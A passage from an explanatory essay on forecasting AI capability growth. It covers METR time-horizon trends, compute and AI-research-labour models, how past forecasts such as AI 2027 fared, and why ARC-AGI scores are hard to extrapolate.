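| 12 hours | 11.2 hours | 11.9 hours |
| 40 hours | 32 hours | 39 hours |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 145 hours |
| 640 hours | 128 hours | 457 hours |

When the horizon is near 12 hours, the curves with and without a ceiling of a few working months differ by about 45 minutes. To tell them apart, METR would have to measure the horizon to within a few per cent, which is far more precise than it can manage. The ceiling would become visible only once growth had clearly slowed, which is too late to forecast the slowdown. The lack of a slowdown so far is therefore weak evidence against such a ceiling.

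### What could slow the growth

Forecasters can't determine the shape of the curve from the data, so they have to reason from what causes the growth. The most obvious cause is compute, and companies can't keep multiplying their spending on it indefinitely.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what a slowdown in compute would do to time horizons. They assume that a model's horizon, Y, depends on its training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A:

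Y = F(A · C)

They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

In this equation, λ determines how much more progress additional experiments bring, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. After a while, algorithms improve at a steady λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, it follows that

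growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when A · C grows by 1%. In the data from 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which requires γ to be constant too. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of horizons, so a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in a family share algorithms. On logarithmic axes, horizon rose with training compute in nearly straight lines with similar slopes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model's training used its compute. The lines flattened slightly at the top, and most of the horizons were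 inferred from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive.

They then applied the equation to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this projection, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years, because models reach a given horizon later at 80% than at 50%, so more of the doublings they need fall after 2028.

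This forecast is out of date in one respect, because it starts from seven-month doublings. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours, they will pass five working months by the start of 2028, and a slowdown then would come too late to delay the one-month milestone. The speed-up also casts some doubt on the equation, because unless compute began growing about twice as fast in 2024, horizons no longer grow in the same proportion to it. But the argument still applies to later milestones, since a company that can't afford ten times as many chips will need some other source of progress.

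Reinforcement learning may have sped up progress, but perhaps only once. A company that uses 2% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by ten and increase its total compute by only 18%, but once the share reaches half, a tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. Companies that started from a small share could therefore improve their models unusually fast for a few years, and it was reasonable in early 2026 to expect that time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months within a year or two.

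By September 2026, the doubling time had shown no clear sign of returning to seven months. Even if it does return, models will keep their gains, since two years of 3.5-month doublings leave horizons about 11 times as long as two years of seven-month doublings would. The trend since 2019 may also have been a series of such gains, with a new method taking over whenever an old one stopped producing them. If so, the end of gains from one method is poor evidence for a lasting slowdown, though the next method might not arrive in time to sustain the trend.

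Training on long tasks also takes a lot of compute. Suppose an agent works five times as fast as a person. One attempt at a month-long task then takes 33 hours, and the developer may learn only whether it succeeded. In the same time, the agent could attempt 33 tasks that take people five hours each, and the developer could learn from each result. Developers can partly avoid this problem by rewarding intermediate steps or by relying on skills that models learn from shorter tasks. So far this must have worked reasonably well, since horizons went from minutes to a working week without slowing. But developers could run the longer attempts partly because compute was growing rapidly, so slower compute growth would make the problem worse.

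### What could speed it up

Better AI models can help build their successors, which can then help even more. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that compute, and not labour, limits research. In an appendix, they relax the assumption and add researchers' labour, L:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · ((1 − α) · growth rate of E + α · growth rate of L)

In the equation, α is the weight on research labour and 1 − α is the weight on experimental compute. The equation was meant for human researchers, but it also shows how much AI labour could speed up algorithmic progress. Suppose α is 0.3 and labour and compute have been growing at the same rate. If AI then makes research labour grow three times as fast while compute growth stays the same, algorithms improve 1.6 times as fast (0.7 + 0.3 × 3). If α is 0.1, they improve only 1.2 times as fast, because researchers spend most of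 their time waiting for experiments.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that labour matters a good deal. According to Infobae, METR also saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, its understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the evaluation, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report, as thezvi points out.

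AI progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. If AI doubles the speed of research but ideas become harder to find just as quickly, progress settles at a faster constant rate. A few months of faster progress at one company can't show which of these is happening. METR's time horizons for public models show no second acceleration after the one that began around 2024.

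Another argument for faster growth is that very long tasks may require few new skills. Somebody who can run a six-month project can probably run a year-long one, but somebody who can follow a one-minute instruction may be unable to plan a day's work. If so, doublings should get easier as horizons lengthen. A system with all the necessary skills would have no limit on its horizon, which only a faster-than-exponential curve can represent.

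METR's data so far offer little support for the argument that extra length adds little difficulty to long tasks. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, difficulty rises steadily with task length beyond 30 minutes, which is the pattern behind ordinary exponential growth in time horizons. Below 30 minutes there is a stretch where longer tasks are almost no harder, but the argument is mainly about tasks of weeks or months, where METR has hardly any data. Such projects may also require skills that a day's work doesn't, such as noticing after three weeks that the plan was wrong, or learning from colleagues.

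### How earlier forecasts have done

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. That deadline is more than three years away, but progress has already been faster than their trend. Doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 to about 6 hours in September 2026. Astra's was about 40 hours, which the trend wouldn't reach until March 2028.

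Malo and colleagues found the same error with a more systematic check. They fitted a trend only to frontier models released before coding agents arrived, which they date to late February 2025, and compared it with the eight record-setting models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, typically 3.6 times as long. Their own forecast may also be too slow. Their faster trend line reaches a horizon of one working week in December 2026, but according to press reports of METR's update, Astra reached it in September.

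*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, was wrong in the opposite direction. It describes AI progress up to 2027, when companies automate coding and then build AI far more capable than people, all within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%, or 16 months.

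These percentages depend on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the lower figures, which are less flattering to them.

The scenario's path for time horizons did worse at first. In August 2025, a reader of tdo's forum notes observed that one of the *AI 2027* curves reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, whereas GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. The reader took this as strong evidence against faster-than-exponential growth. At the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 was at 27 minutes, three doublings below the curve. But according to Malo and colleagues, METR's series reached 3.1 hours with a model released in April 2026. The forecast for December 2025 was badly wrong, but models nearly reached the forecast level four months later.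 A single point was not enough to reject the curve, especially because the 80% horizon is erratic.

Actual progress fell roughly between these forecasts. It was faster than METR's constant doubling time implied and slower than *AI 2027* predicted. That is a respectable record for predictions made in early 2025, but the results don't show which curve is right, because an exponential with a shorter constant doubling time fits them about as well as a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking.

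Forecasts of AI's effect on research have a shorter and worse track record. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's Anthropic report implies a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

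### Right about scores, wrong about effects

Someone who correctly predicted the rise in time horizons could still have been wrong about its effects. Malo and colleagues asked whether companies would stop buying software once agents could build it for them. Packaged software's share of US business investment in software rose from 46.3% in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the share for software that firms wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. If buying habits had changed as fast as horizons, the packaged share should have fallen.

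The national accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would miss the extra output if a team built twice as much for the same pay. In a McKinsey survey, though, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. Nobody has measured how much spending that replaced, or whether the tools still work a year later.

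One project shows how such a gap can arise. In the autumn of 2026, the Craft suite's developers used agents to recreate 12 well-known programs, including Photoshop and Excel, and produced more than 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. The project's own plans list the programs as a median of 50% ready for real work. Writing the code had become very fast, but a customer also needs someone to test it, connect it to other systems and keep it running.

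*AI 2027* has a similar record. In its August 2026 review, the AI Futures Project judged the scenario's section on coding in early 2026 very accurate. The scenario's biggest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, and its prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 had not come true. These outcomes depend on how voters, managers and governments react, which capability curves don't measure.

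### What forecasters use now

The AI Futures Project used to base its forecasts mainly on time horizons. Its main milestone was the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A harder milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, at which the company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. The forecasts have moved by years in both directions:

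| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, project's model | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026, all the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The May 2031 date comes from *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* by the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), who attributes the later dates to a model that gave more weight to shortages of power, data centres and chips. Kokotajlo's medians of late 2029 and mid-2028 come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

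In August 2026, the project gave less weight to time horizons and more to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. It no longer thought anyone could say what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Its members also disagreed too much with others about how sharply the time-horizon curve would bend.

The calculation resembles the one for horizons, but the target is clearer. An uplift of 1 means no help, so uplift minus 1 is assumed to grow exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

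This avoids relying on an uncertain endpoint, but it requires an estimate of the current uplift, which is also uncertain. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 a rough lower limit for that uplift, based on METR's trial with developers. With that value, the same calculation gives spring 2030. His higher estimate relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged how much faster AI made them, but developers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

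The project also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this reassuring, but the agreement would be more reassuring if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results beforehand.

The simple methods in the November update extend trends in research judgement, self-reported uplift and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can handle, rather than trends in time horizons. Most of them predict a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now expect one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

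METR's Anthropic report influenced the forecasters more than any other evidence, so their forecasts share its weaknesses, including the missing evidence. They also reran their older model, keeping only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations is February 2027. But when a model gives something less than a 4% chance and it then happens, the model itself may be wrong, and keeping only its most extreme simulations doesn't fix it. The forecasters acknowledge that the model failed but haven't worked out why. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

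Others are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. METR's simpler, eight-parameter model predicted in February 2026 that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Naam rejects forecasts based on benchmark horizons because he finds a gap between those horizons and everyday research at OpenAI and Google, though he grants that the forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate".

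Forecasters who care about automated research have sensibly turned to measures of research. But time horizons still have one advantage: outsiders can check them, because METR tests public models with a published method. Figures for uplift and automation levels come largely from AI companies' own staff.

### Why ARC-AGI has no trend line of this kind

Researchers cannot extrapolate ARC-AGI scores to predict when AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a working month, because the scores stop at 100% and the benchmark's versions have no common scale. They can at most predict when models will solve the current version, and even those predictions are unreliable.

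The record score on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 1.5% in June. Because a percentage can't exceed 100, a forecaster in June could have extrapolated the odds instead, which had tripled in three months. At that rate, models would have reached 50% around May 2027. Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, eight months earlier. If the score depends on whether a model can work out a game at all, the tiny scores from before models can do so provide almost no information about how soon they will.

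If the time AI systems take to solve each version of ARC-AGI keeps shrinking as it has so far, they will solve the next version within a few months and the one after that almost immediately. But that time depends on how hard the designers make each version.

The time people need for a task doesn't provide a common scale for METR's software tasks and the ARC-AGI puzzles. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about two hours, but it solved 3% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which take people less than three minutes on average.
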